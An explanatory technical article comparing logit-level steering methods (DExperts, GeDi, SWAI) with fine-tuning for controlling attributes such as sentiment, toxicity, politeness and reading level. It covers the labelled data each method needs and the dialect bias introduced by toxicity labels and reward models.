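# Logit-level steering and fine-tuning for controlling attributes of language model output, and the labelled data each needs

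## Attributes, logits and the two places to intervene

Controlled text generation aims to give a language model's output a chosen attribute, such as politeness, a positive tone or an easy reading level. An attribute here means anything about a text that a reader or a classifier can judge. Two well-established methods are logit-level steering and fine-tuning. Logit-level steering leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the scores it gives to possible next words as it writes. Fine-tuning trains the model further so that its ordinary output has the attribute.

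In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) steered the sentiment of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, without changing its weights. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Trust in automation can only evolve from". Steered towards positive sentiment, GPT-2 continued with "awareness and acceptance of the importance of automation to business success". Steered towards negative sentiment, it continued with "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent and artificial". Both continuations fit grammatically after "from" and are still about automation. This matters because a system that answered every prompt with "wonderful, wonderful, wonderful" would score perfectly on positive sentiment but be useless.

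*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as producing text that meets the control condition while staying fluent, helpful and varied. In its examples of failure, "Tomatoes need sun water good grow" stays on topic but is ungrammatical, and "I can't answer" is a harmless but unhelpful reply to someone who has just called a child stupid.

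### From logits to words

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in the partial text (the prompt plus whatever tokens it has generated so far) and puts out a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means nothing by itself. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities:

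$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}$$

Here $z(v)$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

Suppose the prompt is "The soup was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "delicious", "cold" and "salty", with logits 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5. Their exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 4.48, which add up to 14.59. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31 (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding).

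Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to work out how much an intervention disturbs a model. Adding an amount $\delta$ to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against every untouched token by $e^{\delta}$. If 1.5 is added to the logit for "delicious", the logits for "delicious", "cold" and "salty" become 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The least likely word is now the most likely, while the ratio between "cold" and "salty" is the same as before. This is a small example of logit-level steering, and 1.5 is a realistic amount to add. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) settles on the same value for controlling reading level,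 politeness and toxicity in two of Meta's Llama models.

A decoding method then chooses a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, so without steering, the soup example always continues with "cold". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it continues with "cold" about half the time. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the individually negligible tokens together have enough probability that pure sampling eventually picks one. Slides from a University of Washington course illustrate this with the prompt "The city of Paris is", which greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France" and pure sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

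The usual remedy is to cut off the tail. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$. With $p$ at 0.8, the soup example keeps "cold" and "salty" and discards "delicious". The order of cutting and steering therefore matters. Liu and colleagues cut the tail first, so their method can only reweight the candidate set, which is the tokens that GPT-2 already gave enough probability to survive the cut. In the soup example, even strong positive steering could not produce "delicious", because the cut would already have removed it.

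Most systems also have a temperature setting, which divides every logit by the same number before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cold" to 0.67, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.42. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so it makes the output more or less random without favouring any attribute.

### Where each method acts

The last step inside the network is a simple one. As Entesari and colleagues write it, the logits are

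$$z = Wh + b$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, a list of numbers in which the network has summed up the partial text, and $W$ and $b$ are weights, fixed when training ended.

Logit-level steering adds a correction to $z$ after the network computes it. The correction comes from a controller, which may be a table of word scores or a second, usually smaller, model. Turning the controller off restores the original model. The sampler picks a token from the corrected probabilities, the token joins the partial text, and the process repeats. Steering therefore also has an indirect effect, because later predictions depend on the tokens already chosen. Once "delicious" is in the text, the unsteered model is itself more likely to continue praising the soup.

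Before the model receives any prompts, fine-tuning changes $W$, $b$ and the many earlier weights that produce $h$, or else a small set of weights added alongside them. The model then produces different logits, and generation runs as usual.

Prompting and activation editing are easy to confuse with logit-level steering and fine-tuning. Prompting changes only the input text, not the weights or how the logits are calculated. Activation editing changes the hidden states while the network runs. For example, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, shifted GPT-2's stored states in the direction that raised a classifier's score for the attribute. At the last layer, activation editing is hard to distinguish from logit-level steering, because adding a vector $u$ to $h$ gives $W(h+u)+b$, which is the old logits plus $Wu$. Entesari and colleagues' method works this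 way.

### The goal the two share

A language model gives a probability to a whole text as well as to single tokens: multiply together the probability of each token given those before it. Write this as P(text). Write P(attribute | text) for the probability that a finished text has the attribute, as some judge would rate it. Bayes' rule then describes the text that a controlled model ought to produce:

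$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{attribute}) \propto P(\text{text}) \times P(\text{attribute} \mid \text{text})$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The probabilities come from calculating the right-hand side for every possible text, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. A gushing but garbled review scores low on the first factor, and a well-written complaint scores low on the second. Dathathri and colleagues point out that ordinary training supplies only the first factor. The second has to be learned separately, usually from texts that people or another model have labelled for the attribute.

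Steering has to apply the formula one token at a time, and *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) sets out how. The method multiplies the model's probability for each next token by the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if that token comes next. Suppose a review of the soup will end up positive with probability 0.9 after "delicious", 0.2 after "cold" and 0.4 after "salty". Multiplying and rescaling changes the model's probabilities for these words from 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31 to 0.43, 0.26 and 0.31. Because multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, the ideal correction to each logit is the logarithm of the probability that the finished text will have the attribute.

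The 0.2 is hard to calculate because the correct figure averages over everything that could follow "cold", including "and greasy" and "exactly as a gazpacho should be". With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 20 still to write, there are about $10^{94}$ continuations. That is too many to sum over for a real language model, so every steering method relies on an estimate or shortcut.

Fine-tuning arrives at the same formula from another side. One common recipe, reinforcement learning with a penalty, trains the model to earn a high reward $r$ while charging it for drifting away from the original. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which model would be the best possible under this recipe:

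$$\pi^*(\text{text}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P(\text{text}) \, e^{\,r(\text{text})/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $Z$ is the rescaling factor. If the reward is the logarithm of P(attribute | text) and $\beta$ is 1, this is the Bayes formula again. A smaller $\beta$ gives the attribute more weight. With no penalty, the best model would always write the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues list translation, summarisation and dialogue among the tasks where researchers have seen fluency and variety fall in this way. They treat fine-tuning and decoding-time methods as two ways of approximating the same target. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) starts from that target for methods that act only during generation.

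The two need not give the same text. The target may lie beyond what any setting of the weights can represent, and Entesari and colleagues note that their own kind of steering can't reach it in general either. The simplest form of fine-tuning, further training on text that has the attribute, also has a slightly different target, which is to match that text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on film reviews of one sentiment and found that the copies, used on their own, tended to turn every continuation towards films. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure that could explain a disappointing result. The target may be wrong, for example because the judge behind the second factor measures politeness poorly, or the target may be fine but the method doesn't get close to it.

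### What the comparisons measure

Much of the evidence comes from base models, which are trained only to continue text. These include GPT-2 and the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, which An and colleagues chose deliberately. Instruction-tuned models, the kind people usually meet in chatbots, are trained further to follow requests. The distinction matters most when steering is compared with prompting, because a base model may treat "write politely" as one more line to continue. Writers on steering also use "base model" for whichever model the controller acts on, whatever its training. GPT-2 is a base model in both senses when it is the model being steered.

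Controllability here means how reliably the output has the intended attribute according to an evaluator, including when the prompt encourages the opposite. Sentiment control is usually measured as the share of continuations that a classifier labels with the intended sentiment. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each nontoxic prompt and counted how often at least one crossed a toxicity threshold. With unsteered GPT-2 Large, this happened on 52 percent of prompts. The risk for a single continuation is much lower. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, a risk of about 3 percent would be enough to produce that figure.

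Quality covers fluency, relevance to the prompt and variety, plus helpfulness when the model is answering a request. Human raters can judge all of these, but they are slow and expensive, so most papers rely on two automatic measures.

Perplexity stands in for fluency. A second language model reads the output, and the score reflects how surprising it finds each of the $n$ tokens $x_i$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

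A perplexity of 25 means that the reading model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, within limits. The number depends on the reading model and the prompts, so figures from different experiments can't be compared directly. For example, unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 25 on Liu and colleagues' toxicity prompts and 29 on their sentiment prompts. A few outputs with very high perplexity can also raise the average for a method whose other outputs are fine.

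Perplexity also does not always match human judgements of fluency. In a test of topic control, Dathathri and colleagues compared their method with weighted decoding, an older technique that acts directly on the output probabilities. Weighted decoding had the better perplexity, 32 against 44, but human raters found it less fluent, 3.48 against 3.87 on a five-point scale. In their sentiment test, a GPT-2 fine-tuned for positivity had a worse perplexity than their method, 217 against 47, and raters also found it less fluent, by almost the same margin as in the topic test (3.31 against 3.68).

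Repetition probably explains part of the first result, since repetitive text is easy to predict. The other automatic measure detects repetition. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, divided the number of different words in the output by the total number of words to get distinct-1, and did the same with pairs of neighbouring words to get distinct-2. "Good food, good food, good food" has six words and two different ones, so its distinct-1 is 0.33. In the topic test, weighted decoding scored 0.29 and Dathathri and colleagues' method scored 0.36. The measure tends to fall as the sample grows, because common words recur, and a string of random words scores very well on it. Random words would have high perplexity, so it helps to read the two measures together.

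## What labels tell a model, and which labels each method uses

The base model's logits show which tokens are likely, but not which ones would make the text toxic or polite. A controller has to get that information from another source, usually labelled text.

Liu and colleagues use the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" to show what a list of swear words would miss. Both "his" and "her" are ordinary words that could come next, but "his" may lead to "his coat", while "her" suggests an assault. A small language model fine-tuned on toxic comments gives "her" a higher score than "his". Comparing its scores with those of a model fine-tuned on non-toxic comments shows whether each word tends to lead to toxic text. To fine-tune the two models, someone must first label the comments as toxic or non-toxic.

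Changing the logits achieves little unless the labels determine which ones to change. An and colleagues tested this on their controller, a table that scores each token by how much more common it is in text with the wanted label than in text with the other labels. When they shuffled the scores among the tokens and kept the steering procedure the same, accuracy as judged by GPT-4o fell by 28 to 46 percentage points for reading level and by 25 to 36 points for politeness. When they used the table for advanced English to steer towards elementary English, accuracy for elementary English fell from 91.7 to 9.5 percent.

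*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) finds the same dependence on labelled data in nearly the whole field. Most methods need a function that scores whether a text meets the requirement. For style, this is almost always a classifier trained on a labelled dataset. For toxicity, nearly everyone uses the same dataset, a set of online comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, released for a competition in 2019. Requirements that a simple program can check, such as a length of ten words or two sentences, need no labels. A capable language model can also do the labelling, as a later section describes.

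### Fine-tuning uses labels as well

Fine-tuning also needs a source of information about the attribute. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) compared four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 and pointed out that all four use toxic and non-toxic labels. Fine-tuning trains the model directly on the text labelled non-toxic. The other methods use the labels to train a classifier or a small language model, which then influences the output.

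Labels for fine-tuning take several forms, some of them implicit. The simplest is a selection of documents that have the attribute, on which the model continues training. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) also tried putting a marker for toxic or non-toxic in front of each document, so that the marker can later be used to prompt the model for the wanted kind of text. Demonstrations pair a prompt with a good response, such as a customer's complaint with a courteous answer, and training makes that response more probable. The label here is someone's decision that the answer was courteous enough to copy. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

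The model can also write its own text and receive a score for it. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) compares a steering method, RAD, with two fine-tuning methods of this kind, PPO and Quark. Both fine-tuning methods got their sentiment scores from a classifier trained on labelled film reviews.

Methods often differ in whether they need examples of the unwanted text. Training a model further to make it polite requires only polite text, so, as Liu and colleagues note, this approach can move a model towards an attribute but not away from one. Their own controller subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a control strength α and adds the result to the base model's logits, so it needs examples of both wanted and unwanted text.

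If there is no anti-expert and the base model takes its place with α set to 1, the base model's logits cancel and only the expert's remain, so steering is the same as generating from a fine-tuned model. Liu and colleagues measured toxicity in this case and found that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic on 46 percent of prompts, compared with 52 percent for unsteered GPT-2 Large and 13 percent with both an expert and an anti-expert. When the base model replaced the expert instead, the figure was 19 percent, but perplexity was 52, compared with 32 with both.

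Examples of unwanted text accounted for most of the effect in detoxification, but not in sentiment control. On prompts that lead GPT-2 Large to negative text, the negative anti-expert alone produced positive continuations 4 percent of the time, against 36 percent for the expert and anti-expert together. Part of that gap may come from the strength setting, which was 2 for the anti-expert alone and 3.2 for the pair. Still, a difference between the tasks makes sense, because detoxification only requires avoiding toxicity, while text that avoids negativity may be neutral rather than positive.

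Preference pairs bring both sides into fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without building a reward model first. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive the best model this training could reach, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

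Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training, and $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. Liu and colleagues' controller multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power $\alpha$. DPO's formula has the same form, but its exponent is $1/\beta$ and it applies to whole responses instead of single tokens. So some fine-tuning, like most steering, needs both kinds of example.

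In DPO, the quality of the chosen responses matters more than the quality of the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues found that performance hardly changed when they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, but improved consistently with better chosen responses. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for toxicity. Whether to spend more of a labelling budget on positive or negative examples therefore probably depends on whether the goal is to add something to the text or to keep something out. If the rejected responses come from the model itself and β is 1, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, by the same cancellation as with the missing anti-expert.

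### The datasets behind the methods

The table lists the amounts of data that researchers used, which are often far more than the minimum needed (discussed in a later section). DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining), the fine-tuning baseline in many comparisons, continues a model's original training on selected documents. The last row illustrates the form of preference data with RewardBench, a collection for testing reward models that *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) uses.

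| Use | Kind of method | Labels | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, toxicity | Steering | Human votes, sorted into two classes | 159,782 toxic and 1,401,762 non-toxic comments |
| Liu and colleagues, sentiment | Steering | Human ratings from 1 to 5, sorted into two classes | 4,963 positive and 4,650 negative film reviews |
| Deng and Raffel, toxicity | Steering | Continuous human score from 0 to 1 | 2 million comments |
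| Deng and Raffel, sentiment | Steering | Sentiment of each review | Millions of product and film reviews |
| DAPT, toxicity | Fine-tuning | Chosen by a toxicity classifier, non-toxic only | About 150,000 web documents (63 million tokens) |
| DAPT, sentiment | Fine-tuning | Chosen by a sentiment classifier, one set per direction | 13 million tokens of positive and 58 million of negative web text |
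| RewardBench | Testing reward models | Chosen and rejected response to each prompt | 2,985 prompts |

No person judged the DAPT documents. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues used the method from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They ran a large collection of web pages through Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, and kept the least toxic 2 percent. An appendix to their paper lists 1.32 million documents for the same 63 million tokens, an average of 48 tokens each. With 150,000 documents the average is about 420, which is much more plausible for a web page.

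Preference labels can also come without a direct human judgement. People chose the preferred response in some of RewardBench's pairs. For others, the compilers paired a response from a strong model with one from a weaker model and labelled the strong model's response as preferred, assuming it was better.

### How votes become labels

Jigsaw's raters marked each comment as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Jigsaw's paper *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a conversation. People disagree about that, so most comments went to between three and ten raters (VentureBeat, *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*). The published label is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic,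 so seven votes out of ten give a label of 0.7 (Hugging Face, *Civil Comments*).

Each method would treat a comment that three out of ten raters call toxic differently or for a different reason. Deng and Raffel use the continuous score, so their reward model learns to give the comment 0.3. The competition set its threshold at 0.5, so the comment counts as non-toxic. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half its raters did and as non-toxic only if none did, so they would have left this one out. Xu and colleagues would also have left it out, because they removed comments that between 10 and 50 percent of raters called toxic.

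Liu and colleagues' rule appears to have excluded about 438,000 comments that divided the raters, or 22 percent of the dataset. The dataset card, Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, lists 1,999,514 comments, while Liu and colleagues' two sets add up to 1,561,544. They must have drawn on more than the main training portion, because it holds only about 144,000 toxic comments. If the estimate is right, the disputed comments outnumber the toxic ones by almost three to one.

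Leaving out the borderline comments gives the expert and anti-expert a cleaner contrast, but neither model is trained on them. When a comment has few raters, a single vote can also change its label. With four raters, as in the dataset card's example, one vote for toxic removes a comment from the non-toxic set, and two votes label it toxic.

For sentiment, Liu and colleagues kept film reviews rated negative, very negative, positive or very positive, and dropped those with the middle rating. For reading level, An and colleagues used news articles that writers had rewritten at elementary, intermediate and advanced levels. Each article's label is the level it was written at, so no vote was needed.

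### Domain shift

Domain shift means that the labelled texts differ in kind from the text the model will write. Ashok and Póczos consider it almost universal, because people compiled the datasets without a particular language model or set of prompts in mind. Sentiment is the clearest case. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, their own expert models and two other methods learned sentiment from film reviews, while CTRL, a language model trained with codes for the type of text, learned it from Amazon reviews. The test prompts, however, were sentences from general web pages.

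The mismatch hurt the methods in different ways. The positive expert on its own, which tended to write about films, had a perplexity of 64, compared with 29 for GPT-2 Large. CTRL was more fluent but often failed to produce the requested sentiment. On neutral prompts, 62 percent of its text was positive, compared with 50 percent for unsteered GPT-2 Large. DAPT, which was trained on the same kind of web text as the prompts, reached 77 percent with a perplexity of 31.

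The expert and anti-expert together reached 94 percent with a perplexity of 46, although both had trained on film reviews. Models trained on the same domain learn similar wording, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the language about film and leaves mostly the sentiment. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues trained their non-toxic expert on comments from the same source as the toxic ones. If a practitioner collects each class from a different source, the controller will also learn the difference between the sources.

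The classifier that scored the output's sentiment had also learned from film reviews, so it may share some of the experts' errors. Human raters also found the pair better at producing text with the opposite sentiment to the prompt's, so shared errors are less likely to explain the whole result.

Domain effects are easiest to see in An and colleagues' tables of token scores. Their politeness data consists of online requests, apparently from Wikipedia's editors, and "revert", "edit" and "remove" score as impolite, presumably because they turn up when editors quarrel. Steering toward politeness would therefore work against "edit", the most natural word, even in a polite request for an edit. In the reading-level data, "million" and "billion" are among the ten most elementary tokens, while "m" and "bn" rank second and third for intermediate. That looks more like a convention for abbreviating numbers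 than a difference in difficulty.

### Label shift

Label shift is a difference between the proportions of labels in the training data and in the text a classifier is later used on. Ashok and Póczos point out that under 15 percent of the Jigsaw training comments are toxic, and Borkan and colleagues give the exact share as 8.00 percent. A language model used in a hostile setting may produce toxic text much more often. A classifier trained on these comments would then underestimate the risk, because it learns how common toxicity is as well as what it looks like.

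Suppose a classifier was trained on data that is 8 percent toxic, but 40 percent of the unsteered output is toxic in the new setting. For two possible next tokens, the classifier's estimated chances of a toxic ending are 0.01 and 0.30. If toxic text looks the same in both settings, Bayes' rule corrects these estimates by multiplying the odds of toxicity by 7.7, the new overall odds (40 to 60) divided by the old (8 to 92). The corrected chances are 0.07 and 0.77.

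Ideal steering weights each token by the chance that it leads to a non-toxic ending. With the uncorrected figures, the controller favours the safer token by 0.99 to 0.70, or 1.4 to 1, when the correct ratio is 0.93 to 0.23, or about 4 to 1. The controller therefore steers in the right direction but too weakly, and a higher control strength can make up for part of the error.

Some methods are less exposed to label shift. Liu and colleagues' expert and anti-expert are each trained on one class, so the share of toxic comments doesn't enter the ratio between them, although the anti-expert had only about a ninth as much training text. DAPT ranks documents by toxicity and keeps a fixed share, so a change in the overall rate doesn't change the ranking. Ashok and Póczos raise label shift as a possible problem but don't measure how much harm it does in practice.

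### Bias against dialects and identity groups

Researchers have measured the harm from the third fault, bias in who and what gets labelled toxic. Xu and colleagues distinguish two causes. Annotation bias arises when raters unfamiliar with African American English mistake it for toxic language. Sampling bias arises because many toxic comments attack minority groups, so their names appear unusually often in toxic text. In the Jigsaw data, 28 percent of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8 percent of all comments. An and colleagues' table, built from a different dataset, lists "black" and "woman" among the fifty most toxic tokens.

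Classifiers learn these associations. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective on simple made-up sentences. A harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" scored as less toxic than a toxic sentence without it only 43 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. For a later version, whose training data included more harmless sentences with such words, the figure was 91 percent. On real comments, the improvement was clear for short comments but slight overall. Perspective scores were used both to select DAPT's training documents and to evaluate output in the toxicity experiments of Liu and colleagues and of Deng and Raffel, so Perspective's errors can affect both training and evaluation.

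Xu and colleagues measured how this affects detoxified models. They applied DAPT, two methods that intervene during generation, and a filter on finished text to GPT-2 Medium, using Jigsaw labels for all four. One of the two generation-time methods, GeDi, is a form of logit-level steering that adjusts the probabilities with a smaller language model trained on labelled text. They then ran the models on harmless tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English.

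Unmodified GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on the African American English versions. As the researchers increased GeDi's control strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. That ratio overstates what a user would notice, because perplexity rises sharply when a controller makes a few tokens nearly impossible, but it does mean the steered model would hardly ever write such sentences.

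In a human evaluation, which is closer to ordinary use, crowdworkers compared continuations from each detoxified model with those from plain GPT-2, for 50 prompts in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower on African American English prompts, where all the detoxified models tended to change the subject. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often on African American English prompts as on White-aligned English prompts. DAPT lost the least fluency but showed the same bias, so the harm occurs with both steering and fine-tuning.

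Xu and colleagues blame the labels, and their explanation is supported by such different methods failing in the same way. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm comes from biased votes. All the methods were trained on news-site comments and tested on tweets, and they accept that this domain shift explains some of the loss in quality. Repeating the test with corrected labels would separate the causes.

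Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, which learn from preference data, many of them built on newer models from the Llama, Mistral or Qwen families. They removed the programming questions from RewardBench and rewrote the remaining 1,843 examples in African American English, using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. On the rewritten examples, the reward models picked the response labelled as better 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the answer "1234" when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

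All 17 models also scored responses in mainstream English above the rewritten versions, even when the prompt was in African American English. Fine-tuning a language model against such a reward model, or steering with it, would push the output toward mainstream English whatever the user's dialect. The rewriting may account for part of the difference in scores, since student speakers of the dialect rated text from one of the two rule sets only moderately natural, at 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs with human-written texts, six reward models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American English and two showed no significant preference. Those texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which is an unusual input for a reward model, so this mixed result doesn't refute the first. The loss of accuracy on rewritten prompts is the firmer finding, and Mire and colleagues suggest that it comes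 partly from how little African American English the preference datasets contain.

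## Steering with word statistics and pairs of small language models

A controller turns labelled texts into a correction for each possible next token. The simplest way is to count how often each token occurs in each class and store the result in a table. Two older methods, GeDi and DExperts, use small language models instead. Their corrections depend on the preceding words, but the small models need to be trained and run alongside the base model.

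### Counting tokens

An and colleagues' table method, SWAI (Statistical Writing style Aligned Inference), begins by counting how often each token appears in each labelled class, such as elementary, intermediate and advanced English. The counts must use the steered model's tokenizer so that each entry in the table matches one logit.

For a token $v$ and a wanted class $r$, let $c_r(v)$ be the token's count in that class and $N_r$ the total number of tokens there. Let $c_{\neg r}(v)$ and $N_{\neg r}$ be the same figures for all the other classes together. The smoothed log-odds compare the two:

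$$g_r(v) = \log\frac{c_r(v)+a_v}{N_r+A-c_r(v)-a_v} - \log\frac{c_{\neg r}(v)+a_v}{N_{\neg r}+A-c_{\neg r}(v)-a_v}$$

The smoothing term $a_v$ is 1 percent of the token's count across all classes, and $A$ is the sum of these terms over the vocabulary. Without smoothing, a token that never occurs in one of the classes would get an infinite value. A positive value means the token is more common in the wanted class.

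Log-odds alone take no account of how much evidence there is. Suppose the elementary texts contain 100,000 tokens and the other two levels 200,000. "People" occurs 600 times in the elementary texts and 500 times elsewhere, while "canoe" occurs 6 times and 5 times. Both words have log-odds of about 0.86, but a single article about canoeing could have produced the second figure. SWAI therefore divides by an estimate of the standard error:

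$$s_r(v) = \frac{g_r(v)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_r(v)+a_v}+\dfrac{1}{c_{\neg r}(v)+a_v}}}$$

"People" now scores 14.4 and "canoe" 1.4. In the real table, "people" is the most elementary token, with a score of 13.7.

This division favours common words and punctuation. The full stop is the second most elementary token and the comma the fifth most advanced, presumably because easy texts have shorter sentences. "Being", "as" and "by" also score high for advanced English, as do the endings "-ed" and "-ing". *DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, 2026) built very similar tables and points out that such tokens affect the grammar of what follows. Once "being" is in the text, the model is likely to continue with a participle, so a table of single tokens can still change sentence structure.

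With the table ready, SWAI repeats four steps for every token it generates:

1. Take the 100 tokens with the highest logits as the candidate set.
2. Look up each candidate's score, using zero for any token missing from the table.
3. Add 1.5 to the logits of the 50 candidates with the highest scores.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities and sample a token.

The scores only determine which candidates receive the boost, so a token that scores 13 gets the same 1.5 as one that scores 0.3. Adding 1.5 multiplies a token's odds against an unboosted one by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, and leaves the odds between two boosted tokens unchanged. An and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.8, which divides every logit by 0.8 and raises the factor to about 6.5.

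The effect depends on how certain the base model is. At a temperature of 1, boosting half of the candidates could, for example, raise their combined probability from 30 percent to 66 percent. But after "the United", a model might give 99 percent to "States". If "States" is in the unboosted half, the boosted tokens rise only from 1 percent to about 4 percent. The base model's confidence therefore keeps set phrases and grammar mostly intact, even though the table contains very little information about them.

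Always boosting half the candidates means that, when few of them are characteristic of the wanted class, some tokens are boosted without evidence that they fit it. In the politeness tests, 28 to 36 percent of the boosted tokens weren't in the table. When the target was toxic text, 7 percent of the boosted tokens had scores that associated them with non-toxic text.

Even so, most of the steering effect comes from the scores. In An and colleagues' earlier test with altered tables, shuffling the scores lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points, and using another class's table lowered it by up to 82. On politeness, using the wrong table lowered accuracy by about 50 points. A shuffled table has no information about the class, so the output moves back towards what the unsteered model would write, while another class's table steers the output towards that class.

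Three annotators also sorted steered texts by reading level. They chose the intended level for 78 percent of the elementary texts, 63 percent of the intermediate ones and 73 percent of the advanced ones, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

The table may explain why intermediate English is harder to steer towards. An and Han steered diffusion language models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps. Their annotators recognised 92 percent of elementary texts, 57 percent of intermediate and 60 percent of advanced. The table had 206 tokens that scored above 2 for elementary, 183 for advanced and only 4 for intermediate. They conclude that a class is easier to steer towards when it has more distinctive tokens. That fits the intermediate class but not the advanced one, which had almost as many high-scoring tokens as elementary but did little better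 than intermediate. Texts in the middle of a scale are also easy to mistake for their neighbours. Still, the count takes minutes, and finding only a few distinctive tokens is a reason to doubt that a table will be enough.

An and Han cap the scores at 8 and add a multiple of the score, instead of a constant, to the logit. At the strength they use for one of the two models, this adds 5.6 to the logit of "people", which multiplies its odds by about 270. At a higher strength, steering towards politeness produced "for you please for for you for you". The table gives "please" the same boost at every position, however many times the text already contains it.

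### One small model with two codes

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) replaces the table with a small language model. Each labelled training text begins with a control code, such as "positive" or "negative", and the model learns to predict text that matches the code. The experiments used GPT-2 Medium (345 million weights) to steer GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion).

During generation the small model reads the partial text twice, once after each code. Each reading gives a probability for every possible next token. Bayes' rule then turns the two sets of probabilities into the chance that the text so far, including the candidate token, belongs to the wanted class:

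$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t}P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)}{\sum_{c' \in \{c,\bar c\}}P(c')\prod_{j=1}^{t}P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c')}$$

Here $c$ is the wanted code, $\bar c$ is the unwanted code, and $x_{1:t}$ is the text up to and including the candidate. $P(c)$ is the prior probability of the wanted code, often set to one half.

Suppose "The soup was" is equally likely under both codes. The small model gives "delicious" a probability of 0.36 after the positive code and 0.04 after the negative one. For "cold" the figures are 0.08 and 0.32, and for "salty" they are 0.10 and 0.15. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 for the positive class, which the earlier soup example assumed. GeDi thus uses the class probability of the text so far as an estimate of the finished text's class.

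GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the class probability raised to a power $\omega$, then rescales:

$$P_{\omega}(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

With $\omega$ at 1, the result matches the earlier soup example. With $\omega$ at 2, the probabilities of "delicious", "cold" and "salty" become 0.68, 0.09 and 0.22. GeDi also discards the candidates with the lowest class probabilities, but it always keeps those above a threshold and enough others to retain a minimum share of the total probability.

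GeDi steers with a small language model because it is faster than an ordinary classifier. A classifier would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 times per step for GPT-2, whereas GeDi's small model runs twice. Steering increased GPT-2 XL's time per token by a little under 60 percent.

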